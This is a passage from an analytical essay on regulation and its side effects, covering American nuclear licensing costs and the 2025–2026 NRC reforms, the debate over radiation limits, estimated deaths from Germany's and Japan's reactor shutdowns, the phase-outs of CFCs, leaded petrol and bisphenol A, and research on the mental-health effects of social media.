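AI Impacts says that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a fierce critic of nuclear regulation, attributed only a fourfold increase to regulation in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He reported that Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois utility, paid $146 per kilowatt for a plant finished around 1970 and $1,880 for plants finished in the mid-1980s, about thirteen times as much. Consumer prices nearly tripled over that period, so the real increase was a little more than fourfold. Cohen's figure therefore assumes that regulation caused nearly all of the real increase.

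If the real cost of a plant quadrupled but regulation caused only 30% of the increase, the plant would have cost 3.1 times the original price without the new rules. The rules would then have made it about 30% more expensive. This is only a rough lower figure, because it combines a utility's history with a share estimated for a somewhat different period. The effect probably lies between this figure and Cohen's factor of four.

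A tenfold figure appears in a paper by Peter Lang (2017), which AI Impacts cites on the loss of learning. Lang took the rapid early growth of nuclear power and the rate at which costs fell as the first reactors were built, and projected both forward to 2015. He found that nuclear power in 2015 could have cost about a tenth of what it did. His comparison is with plants that nobody built, and the trend he used depends heavily on expensive early reactors. It also doesn't separate the effect of regulation from the effects of slower demand or bad management. It is reasonable to think that some learning was lost, but the tenfold claim holds only if learning would have continued at its early pace for decades and regulation alone stopped it, and neither the American nor the French record supports that.

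### What the rules bought

The accident at Three Mile Island exposed weaknesses that cost little to fix. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open and operators made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island before the accident in March 1979. The passengers on the TWA flight in 1974 had also died because a lesson was not passed on.

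After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC made plants improve their instruments and train operators in simulators, and it stationed inspectors permanently at every site. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. The institute reports its ratings privately to the chief executives, and insurers take them into account. The companies had good reason to police each other, because another serious accident at any plant might have closed every plant.

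A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns in 1980 and one or none a year by the late 1990s. Over a similar period, average output rose from 56% of the reactors' theoretical maximum to about 90%, so the same reactors generated about 60% more electricity. Utilities might never have made these gains without the reforms, although other changes helped. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that output rose by about 10% at plants that states had opened to competition and larger companies had bought.

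The training and inspections that produced much of this improvement cost far less than redesigning a plant halfway through construction. The average effect of regulation on cost is therefore a poor basis for deciding which rules to drop.

### Why regulators prefer to refuse

A regulator can err by approving something dangerous or by refusing something safe and useful. When an approved reactor melts down, everyone knows who licensed it. People may pay more for electricity or breathe more pollution because a regulator refused a good reactor, but they can't trace this to the refusal. AI Impacts also points out that regulators get little credit when something they approved goes well. Frances Kelsey became a national hero for holding up thalidomide, but few officials become famous for approving a good drug quickly. A sensible official who wants to keep the job will therefore ask for another study,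 even when its expected benefit is smaller than the loss from waiting.

The incentives that push regulators toward caution don't always prevail. In 2001 NRC staff suspected that the reactor at Davis-Besse might have dangerous cracks and prepared to order it to shut down by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the agency let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's finances had strongly influenced the delay. Shutting down a running plant immediately costs its owner money, and the owner can complain, whereas nobody in particular speaks for plants that were never built.

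### The reform of 2025 and 2026

In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the consequences of doing without nuclear power. He wanted to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. He ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to cap the hourly fees it charges applicants. It must also set a high bar for demanding design changes during construction, because such changes did so much damage in the 1970s. The order, issued in May 2025, gave the agency until 23 November 2026 to finish a complete revision of its regulations.

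Trump was only partly right to blame the NRC when he complained that it had failed to license reactors and that only two of those it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The agency licensed fourteen large reactors between 2012 and 2018. Companies finished two, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, abandoned two partly built ones in South Carolina, and never started the other ten. Cheap natural gas made new reactors unattractive and, in the years before the order, helped to close about a dozen existing ones, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. The United States had already tried to stop disruptive changes, with a 1985 rule that made the NRC justify most new demands on existing plants and a 1989 procedure that settles most design questions before construction. The two Vogtle reactors used that procedure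 and still cost more than $30 billion, partly because work began before the detailed design was complete.

The NRC met part of the timetable. In March 2026 it approved optional rules for advanced reactors that rely more on calculated accident risk and omit the ALARA wording (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). By July it had proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called perhaps the most consequential in a generation. In October it issued a final rule that lets applicants reuse safety data from reactors tested by the Energy and Defense Departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that critics feared this would weaken civilian oversight, and that the NRC replied it would still review each application independently.

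In November the NRC published final rules that set deadlines for legal challenges to a licence in cases that begin on or after 3 December. It dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Under another change, the agency's independent panel of reactor safety experts would no longer routinely review licence renewals or the agency's safety research. That change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

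### The fight over radiation limits

Trump also told the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the model but drop ALARA. It found no scientific basis for a safe threshold and no accepted alternative to the model. It had reached much the same conclusion in 2021, when it rejected petitions to abandon the model. But it now argued that, under ALARA, operators had been reducing tiny doses "without a reasonable stopping point".

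The proposal would keep the annual limits of 0.1 rem for the public and 5 rem for workers. Operators could apply for higher public limits, and they could let a worker exceed the annual limit if the worker's five-year total stays within bounds. Below the limits, fixed requirements would replace the general duty to reduce doses. Operators would not have to analyse public doses below 0.025 rem a year. Between that and the limit, they could use a price such as $5,200 per person-rem to decide whether more protection is worthwhile. ASNT (2026), a society for industrial testing specialists, reported that the comment period closed on 31 August after the NRC refused to extend it.

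The best argument for the change is that an explicit price shows operators when to stop reducing doses, which they had no clear way to decide before. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reports that the American Nuclear Society, which represents nuclear professionals, says ALARA was meant to balance costs against benefits but has often become a practice of minimising doses. Some supporters of nuclear power would go further. Jack Devanney, in *Trump's NRC Executive Order*, calls the linear model biological nonsense because it ignores the body's ability to repair DNA. Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* (2025) argues that studies have consistently failed to find significant harm from doses below 10 rem received slowly.

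Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States and found that deaths from solid cancers rose with radiation dose, even when they counted only doses below roughly 10 rem. The effects of much smaller doses are harder to study. One person in five dies of cancer, and a tiny increase is hard to detect among those deaths, so failing to detect harm at such doses is weak evidence that they are safe.

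In a press release (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh defends the proposal by saying that the dose limits have not changed. But actual exposures are far below the limits, partly because of ALARA. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, told Scientific American that he was not sure public doses would stay low without pressure from regulators. David Richardson, who led the study of nuclear workers, estimates that receiving the full 5 rem every year of a career would raise a worker's lifetime risk of cancer by about 20 percentage points, far more than other industries normally tolerate. The Committee to Bridge the Gap's *CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026) goes further and calls the existing limits outdated and unsafe.

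The expected savings are also small. The NRC puts them at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, or roughly $100,000 per reactor if hospitals and other users saved nothing. Caffrey, who thinks operators took dose reduction too far, finds it "comical" to suggest that such a sum prevents new plants. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) objects that the NRC should count extra exposure as a cost. The NRC values each person-rem at $5,200, so about 1,800 extra person-rem a year, or some 20 per reactor, would cancel the savings. The NRC says operators need not change their current practices, but they would save little if none of them did.

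Faster licensing could matter more, because delay is expensive, but it requires people who can judge a new design quickly. According to FedScoop, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. An agency with a fixed deadline and too few experts has to rely more on what applicants tell it, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

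## What replaces a technology that is shut down

When a government closes a power plant, people still need electricity, so another source supplies it and does harm of its own. The net benefit of a closure is therefore the harm it removes, minus the harm the substitute does and the benefits people lose. If a solvent kills 100 people a year and a ban makes its users switch to one that kills 70, the ban saves 30 lives a year. The government then has to weigh those lives against a higher price or poorer performance.

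In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener compare the danger a policy is meant to reduce, which they call the target risk, with any danger the policy creates or increases, which they call a countervailing risk. They classify cases by whether the countervailing risk is the same kind of danger as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same people | Other people |
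|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: a packaging maker replaces one hormone-like chemical with another | Risk transfer: a country closes its reactors and buys power from reactors just across the border |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: people near a closed reactor breathe more coal smoke | Risk transformation: carbon dioxide from the replacement coal harms people in other countries |

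A teenager who loses one app and moves to a similar one would be a case of risk offset.

The framework is easy to abuse, because a company that dislikes a rule can always think of a way it might backfire. The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz objected in 2002 that analysts searched for side effects that make regulation look worse and neglected those that make it look better. For example, a rule that closes a coal plant to limit global warming also reduces soot. A fair account has to estimate both the good and the bad side effects, which economists have rarely tried to do for a whole industry, although they have done it for Germany's nuclear phase-out.

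### Germany after Fukushima

Nuclear plants supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity before 2011, and Angela Merkel's government had recently extended the lives of the newer ones into the 2030s. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government took eight of the seventeen reactors offline. By the end of May it had decided to keep them closed and to shut the other nine by 2022. It made that decision without a cost-benefit assessment, according to *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020).

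Comparing the years before and after 2011 can't isolate the effect of Germany's reactor closures, because coal also became cheaper and renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017. In the working paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) therefore estimated what each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open.

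The economists used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses a series of questions, such as whether demand was high or whether the plant burned gas, to sort past cases into groups of similar ones. Its prediction for a new case is the average of the group that case falls into. They trained the model on about 4.5 million hourly observations of individual plants from 2015 onward, along with the weather, each plant's running costs and the availability of other plants. They treated each border crossing as a power plant whose output was the electricity flowing into Germany.

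To model what would have happened without the phase-out, they assumed that the closed reactors would have run at 80% of capacity on average. They subtracted that output from the demand the other plants had to meet and ran the model again. The difference between the two sets of predictions is their estimate of the phase-out's effect. The model was mediocre at predicting individual plants hour by hour, explaining 61% of the variation in data held back for testing, but it explained 93% of the variation in yearly averages.

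By this estimate, the closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours (53 billion kilowatt-hours) of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied 28.5 terawatt-hours of the replacement, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and wholesale electricity cost about 4% more. Output from German coal plants stayed roughly at its 2010 level until 2017, but the economists claim it would have fallen if the reactors had kept running.

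Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, most of it from 1,100 additional deaths a year caused by air pollution. The closures also reduced accident risk and the need for waste storage, which earlier studies had valued at €1–4 per megawatt-hour. At $3 per megawatt-hour, that benefit was worth less than $0.2 billion a year.

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), the journal version of the study, with the same co-authors, put the cost at €3–8 billion a year. Jarvis's doctoral dissertation, *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation* (2020), includes an intermediate version with a central estimate of about €3 billion. That version helps to explain why the estimate fell.

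| | Working paper | Dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 2010–2017 | 2010–2019 |
| Extra renewable power credited to the phase-out | None | 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2020 |
| Additional deaths per year | 1,100 | 700 |
| Value placed on preventing one death | $7.9 million | €2.56 million |
| Cost of those deaths | $8.7 billion | €1.8 billion |
| Cost of additional carbon dioxide | $1.8 billion | Left out |
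| Extra cost of producing electricity | $1.6 billion | €1.2 billion |
| Total per year | About $12 billion | About €3 billion |

The value placed on a life accounts for most of the difference. At €2.56 million each, even the original 1,100 deaths would have cost only €2.8 billion. Economists infer such values from how much money people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of dying, and the results vary widely. Jarvis obtained totals between €1.4 billion and €8.7 billion with other assumptions about the value of a life and about renewables.

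He left out carbon dioxide because German power plants are in the European Union's emissions trading system, which caps total emissions. If they emit more, companies elsewhere have to emit less. That holds only when the cap is tight, and in the 2010s companies held a large surplus of permits, so leaving carbon dioxide out entirely probably understates the damage. At €50 a tonne, carbon dioxide would add about €1.1 billion a year.

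### Objections to the German estimate

Any estimate of the effect of Germany's reactor closures depends on what it assumes would have happened without them. Two of the eight reactors closed in 2011, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, had been idle almost continuously since 2007 because of technical faults, so assuming they would have run at 80% of capacity exaggerates the lost output. An agreement from the early 2000s would also have closed all the reactors by about 2022, so the 2011 decision had a smaller effect compared with that plan than with the extension Merkel had just granted.

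The test of the model's accuracy is also too easy, because the economists divided their data into training and test sets at random. This puts neighbouring hours from the same plant in both sets, and the model can do well on an hour when it was trained on the hour before. Jarvis warns that the method is unreliable for individual plants in individual hours and for conditions very different from those in the data. The study also leaves out deaths from pollution in neighbouring countries, including any caused by foreign plants that exported more power to Germany, which makes the cost look too small.

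Supporters of the phase-out say wind and solar power replaced the reactors, since renewable output grew by more than nuclear output fell. The Toulouse School of Economics replies that the replacement has to be available when people want electricity, and solar panels produce nothing on a winter evening. How to judge the phase-out also depends on whether Germany would have built as many wind and solar farms with its reactors still running. If so, the new farms would have displaced coal, and the phase-out wasted that opportunity. If the phase-out caused Germany to build them, it deserves credit for the coal they displaced.

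Evidence supports both views. The government guaranteed renewable producers a price above the market rate, so investors could make money even if the reactors stayed open. But after the phase-out decision, it raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30% to 35% of electricity. Jarvis assumes that the phase-out caused this increase, in which case fossil fuels replaced a little over half of the lost nuclear output and additional renewables about a quarter. If the phase-out added twice as much renewable output, coal plants produced less in some later years than they would have with the reactors open. At the other extreme, Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues claim that fossil fuels replaced nearly all of the lost output. Their source, *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, is a campaign group's report with data up to March 2026.

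Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, says that coal and imports remain the main replacements for Germany's reactors even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. That makes it hard to defend the claim that closing the reactors did not harm health. It doesn't establish how much faster investment to allow for, because that depends on what German politicians would have done if the reactors had stayed open.

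The death estimates are also uncertain because doctors cannot identify a person killed by a particular coal plant, so researchers multiply a small rise in pollution by a large population. A European study of more than 350,000 people found that death rates were about 7% higher for each additional 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. Using readings from pollution monitors, Jarvis estimated that the phase-out raised the average concentration near power plants by only 0.02 micrograms, from about 14.5. That implies roughly 0.03% more deaths among the people exposed, far too few to see in mortality statistics. From these readings he estimated about 370 deaths a year, compared with 700 when he started from the plants' reported emissions. He prefers 700 because that estimate covers more pollutants and uses a better analysis of how they spread.

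This reasoning closely resembles the linear no-threshold model of radiation, which many supporters of nuclear power reject. Someone who accepts the reasoning for air pollution but rejects it for radiation should explain why. The best reason is that researchers have found higher death rates at the pollution levels Europeans ordinarily breathe, whereas the radiation doses the public receives from nuclear plants are too small for such studies to detect an effect. Even so, estimating deaths from a change of 0.02 micrograms requires extrapolation.

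Estimates for the whole phase-out differ even more. In *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint on all seventeen reactors, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) calculate that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tons of greenhouse gases. WePlanet's *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?* cites almost 20,000 deaths by 2023. WePlanet also published the campaign report above, which shares two authors with the preprint. No single death toll deserves much confidence when estimates from such closely connected sources differ by a factor of more than three, although all of them attribute deaths to the phase-out.

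These calculations also omit the danger of depending on Russia for fuel, which became obvious in 2022. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany got 55% of its natural gas and more than half of its hard coal from Russia, according to Deschenes. The phase-out increased Germany's need for both fuels, though it was not the main cause of that dependence.

### How likely an accident would have to be

People who disagree about the risk of an accident can still judge the phase-out by calculating how much risk it must remove to pay for itself. The required reduction in the yearly probability of an accident is the annual cost of the phase-out divided by the cost of an accident. If the phase-out costs €3 billion a year and an accident would cost €300 billion, it must reduce that probability by 1 percentage point, or prevent about one accident per century.

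Jarvis and colleagues cite a Japanese estimate that Fukushima will cost $330–750 billion over forty years. The table uses figures near the ends of that range and adds an estimate of €6 trillion for an extreme accident. The €6 trillion figure comes from a 2011 study by Versicherungsforen Leipzig, an insurance research firm, for Germany's renewable energy federation.

| Annual cost of closure | Accident costing €300 billion | Accident costing €700 billion | Accident costing €6 trillion |
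|---|---|---|---|
| €1.4 billion | 0.47% | 0.20% | 0.02% |
| €3 billion | 1.0% | 0.43% | 0.05% |
| €8 billion | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.13% |

The world's nuclear plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had two accidents on the largest scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. Germany had closed eleven reactors by the end of 2019. At this rate, the closures removed about a 0.11% chance of such an accident each year, a ninth of the 1% they needed to remove in the simple example.

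Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), whose work Jarvis and colleagues cite, estimate a lower rate. They put the chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world at 50% every 60 to 150 years, or 0.5–1.2% a year. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its share of the risk would be at most 0.02–0.05% a year, even counting the reactors still running in 2019. On these figures, the risk would have had to be at least twenty times higher for the closures to break even.

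Jarvis and colleagues did a similar calculation for the 21 years from 2011 to 2032, using their original cost estimate of $12 billion a year. They assumed that all the reactors would have closed by 2032 even without the phase-out. The total came to about $250 billion, so if an accident would cost $750 billion, the closures would need to remove a one-in-three chance of an accident to justify their cost.

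Two accidents are too few to estimate any rate reliably. German reactors were probably safer than average, since they had the strong containment buildings that Chernobyl lacked and did not face tsunamis. But Germany is densely populated, and an accident there could cost more than Fukushima, where the wind carried much of the radioactive material out to sea. If an accident cost €6 trillion, a closure costing €3 billion a year would break even at a 0.05% annual chance of an accident, which the historical record does not rule out. However, a disaster at least eight times as costly as Fukushima must be rarer, so the frequency of accidents like Fukushima would overstate its probability.

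A cautious government might still pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. Jarvis and colleagues accept this, but think that only extreme risk aversion could justify the phase-out. Their later estimates are lower, which weakens the argument but does not reverse it. If the risk is of accidents on the scale of Fukushima, the closures probably did more harm than good, unless they caused a very large expansion of renewable power.

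### Japan and the reactors nobody built

Japan also stopped its reactors after Fukushima, and by May 2012 none was running. Utilities imported more coal, oil and gas, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied whether the higher prices killed people by discouraging them from heating their homes.

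Regions had relied on nuclear power to different degrees, so their electricity prices rose by different amounts. The economists used these differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use, and whether cold weather became deadlier where prices rose more. They attributed at least 1,280 additional deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities in 2011–2014 to the price increases. These cities contain 28% of the population, so the national total would be about 4,600 if the effect was the same everywhere. The economists compared their figure with the 1,232 deaths caused by the evacuation around Fukushima, and concluded that stopping the reactors had killed more people than the accident.

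That comparison is weaker now that Fukushima prefecture has linked more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, though some of these people had fled the tsunami rather than the reactor accident. The conclusion therefore depends on extending the result from the large cities to the rest of Japan, where homes and heating differ. The government was also urging everybody to save electricity. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), found that these campaigns raised mortality, especially on very hot days, and that appeals to the public explained most of the fall in electricity use. Even with every reactor closed, Japan could have prevented some of the deaths by subsidising heating or exempting older people from the appeals. However, Neidell and colleagues did not count deaths from the pollution that the replacement fuels caused, which would add to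 the toll of the closures.

The largest estimate of harm from giving up nuclear power is for plants that were never built. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang compared how fast countries added reactors before and after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. They found that growth slowed sharply after the accident and that democracies accounted for most of the slowdown. They estimated that the missing plants would have prevented enough air pollution to save about 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

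The American figure of 141 million years of life lost is hard to believe. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, as demand slowed and construction costs rose, so Chernobyl could not have caused most of the decline. The figure also seems too large. Parson estimates that American coal plants caused 13,200 deaths in 2010, which comes to 132,000 years of life lost at about ten years per death. At that rate, losing 141 million years would take more than a thousand years. Coal plants were several times deadlier in the 1980s and 1990s, but that explains only a small part of the difference. The finding that reactor construction slowed more in democracies is more credible than the estimate of life lost, because it requires far fewer assumptions.

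### Better substitutes and worse ones

Germany and Japan shut down reactors faster than they could build clean plants to replace them. Germany also closed its nuclear plants before its coal plants, which by law may run until 2038. Governments that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals handled replacement much better, partly because they set a schedule and gave companies a reason to develop substitutes.

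Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators in the 1930s as a safer substitute for coolants that were poisonous or flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for alternatives in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and the alternatives looked more expensive. It resumed the search in 1986 as governments negotiated a treaty.

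The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later agreed to phase CFCs out by 1996, or by 2010 in developing countries, and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that refused to join, so a producer gained little by moving abroad. Companies adopted new coolants, and many electronics manufacturers found that they could clean circuit boards with water or change the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. A United Nations assessment published in 2023 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

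Even this success required several rounds of substitution. Some early replacements still damaged ozone, though much less than CFCs did. Hydrofluorocarbons do not damage it, but a common one warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The main CFC it replaced was more than 10,000 times as powerful as carbon dioxide, so the switch was better for both ozone and the climate. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons as well.

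Substitutes for lead in petrol existed long before it was phased out. Oil companies had added lead since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, although they knew that ethanol or more intensive refining could also prevent knocking at a higher cost. Americans began to switch to unleaded petrol in the mid-1970s, when carmakers installed catalytic converters that lead would have ruined. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the remaining lead by about 90% within a year, after calculating that the benefits would be several times the cost of roughly $600 million a year. Average lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, helped by the removal of lead from food cans. Drivers lost almost nothing because they could keep using their cars. One replacement additive, MTBE, later contaminated groundwater and was banned by states, but refiners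 could remove it without going back to lead.

Bisphenol A shows how a ban can achieve very little. Manufacturers used it in hard plastic bottles, the linings of food cans and the coating of till receipts. It imitates the hormone oestrogen, and Canada and the European Union banned it from baby bottles around 2010. Many companies switched to bisphenol S, which has a similar structure, and could truthfully label their products free of bisphenol A. Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 laboratory and animal studies in 2015 and found that bisphenols S and F were about as hormonally active as bisphenol A.

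Regulators disagree about how much harm bisphenol A does at ordinary exposures. The European Food Safety Authority lowered its safe daily intake by a factor of 20,000 in 2023, while American regulators still considered its approved uses in food packaging safe. The switch to bisphenol S looks like a poor choice under either assessment, because it either left a serious hazard in place or replaced a well-studied chemical with a less familiar one for little benefit. In December 2024, the European Union extended its bisphenol A ban to other food packaging and to other bisphenols that it classifies as hazardous, including bisphenol S.

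## Measuring and regulating the harms of social media

Governments could tell that removing lead from petrol was working because doctors could measure the lead in people's blood. No such test exists for social media. Critics blame it for depression, anxiety, lost sleep and eating disorders, but these have many other causes, and nobody can pick out the teenagers who would have been well without Instagram.

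The effects also vary between users, and an average can hide the difference. An app may put one lonely teenager in touch with friends and show another endless dieting videos. Suppose 10% of users lose half a standard deviation of well-being (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average), while the other 90% each gain a tenth as much. The average falls by only 0.005 standard deviations, too little for a study to detect, although one user in ten is much worse off.

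The companies also hold the best data. They record what each person sees and for how long, while outside researchers often have to ask people to estimate their time online. The NRC keeps inspectors at every American reactor, but the public has learned about much of the research at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, through leaks and lawsuits. Court filings released in 2025 describe Project Mercury, an internal study from 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result and says the method was flawed.

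### What happens when people start or stop

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, which created a natural experiment. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that were still waiting. For example, if the share of students with depression rose by 4 percentage points at a college with Facebook and by 2 points at one without it, the estimated effect would be 2 percentage points. The rise at the college without Facebook is taken as what would have happened anyway, so the method works only if the two colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend.

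Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, and more of them said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. Braghieri and colleagues think the likely cause is that students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, reports that the study found a 9% rise in depression and a 12% rise in generalised anxiety disorder, whereas The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* gives 7% for depression and 20% for anxiety. The study measures the effect on everyone at a college, including students who never joined Facebook. But Facebook then had no like button or phone app, and it had no news feed until late 2006, so the result may not apply to today's platforms.

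In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid 580 people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections, and compared them with 1,081 people who kept using it. The people who stopped were slightly happier, saw more of their friends and family, and knew less about the news. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) describes the experiment as the largest of its kind to that date, and reports that the people who stopped also spent less time on other social media and that many continued to use Facebook less afterward.

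*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, with about 35,000 people, before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers, who worked with Meta employees, paid some participants to stay off one platform for six weeks and compared them with people who stayed off it for only the first week.

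| Study | Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | Colleges with and without Facebook | Mental health 0.085 standard deviations worse with Facebook |
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | Four weeks off Facebook or normal use | Well-being 0.09 better without it |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025), Facebook | Six weeks off or one week off | Emotional state 0.060 better after six weeks |
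| Allcott and colleagues (2025), Instagram | Six weeks off or one week off | Emotional state 0.041 better after six weeks |

These effects are small for an individual but could matter across a whole population. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. If 10% of people are ill enough to need treatment and everyone improves by that amount, the share who need treatment falls to about 9%. This calculation assumes that everyone benefits equally, but the larger experiment suggests that they don't. Women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect and people over 35 for most of the Facebook effect, although the researchers describe this breakdown as exploratory.

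The experiments share several weaknesses. The participants were adults who had agreed to stop for money, and they knew whether they had stopped when they reported how they felt. Giving up Facebook may also be unusually pleasant in the weeks before an election. On the other hand, each person left while their friends stayed, and anyone who missed invitations or jokes as a result would miss fewer if everybody left together. The college study avoids that problem because Facebook reached whole campuses at once.

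### The dispute over teenagers

None of these studies establishes how social media affects children. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the decline in teenagers' mental health that began in the early 2010s. In American government surveys, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had major depression in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. Haidt says the decline coincided with the spread of smartphones and appeared at about the same time in several English-speaking and Nordic countries. He thinks social media does harm by disrupting sleep, replacing time spent with friends, fragmenting attention and creating compulsive habits.

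The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that most studies find small, mixed or no effects, and that young people who are already depressed may use social media more. Other critics point out that youth suicide did not rise in every country where smartphones spread. Some of the American increase may reflect new screening guidelines and changes in how hospitals record self-harm. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research in 2023 and found too little evidence to conclude that social media had changed adolescent health across the population.

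Much of the argument is about how to interpret the correlation between technology use and well-being. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that the analysis combined boys with girls and television with social media. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at around 0.2, which would explain 4% of the variation. Either correlation could partly reflect girls going online because they were unhappy.

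Haidt also argues that experiments on individuals miss the main harm, because a teenager who quits alone still lives among friends who are on their phones. This objection is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to test. The studies of adults make it plausible that social media harms some teenagers, particularly young women. They don't show that it caused most of the rise in depression, which was far larger than any effect in the table.

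### Users who would pay to abolish an app

People spend hours a day on social media, and economists usually infer from such use that a product benefits its users. In the 2020 deactivation study, participants stated how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks. The average answer of about $180, multiplied by 172 million American users, implied that Facebook was worth $31 billion to them every four weeks.

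Researchers get honest answers to such questions by making some of the offers real. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), Instagram users said which sums on a list they would accept to leave the platform for a month. The researchers selected one in 200 respondents at random and could carry out any of that person's choices. Someone who would accept $40 but claims to need $60 would miss out on a real offer of $50.

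In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues used real payments to ask American college students about TikTok and Instagram, and added a question about what they would pay for everyone to leave. The average amounts below come from the paper's 2023 version and from the Becker Friedman Institute's publication of the same title.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
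|---|---|---|
| A user leaves while others stay | User must receive $59 | User must receive $47 |
| Everyone leaves, including the user | User would pay $28 | User would pay $10 |
| Others leave, and the person has no account | Non-user would pay $67 | Non-user would pay $39 |

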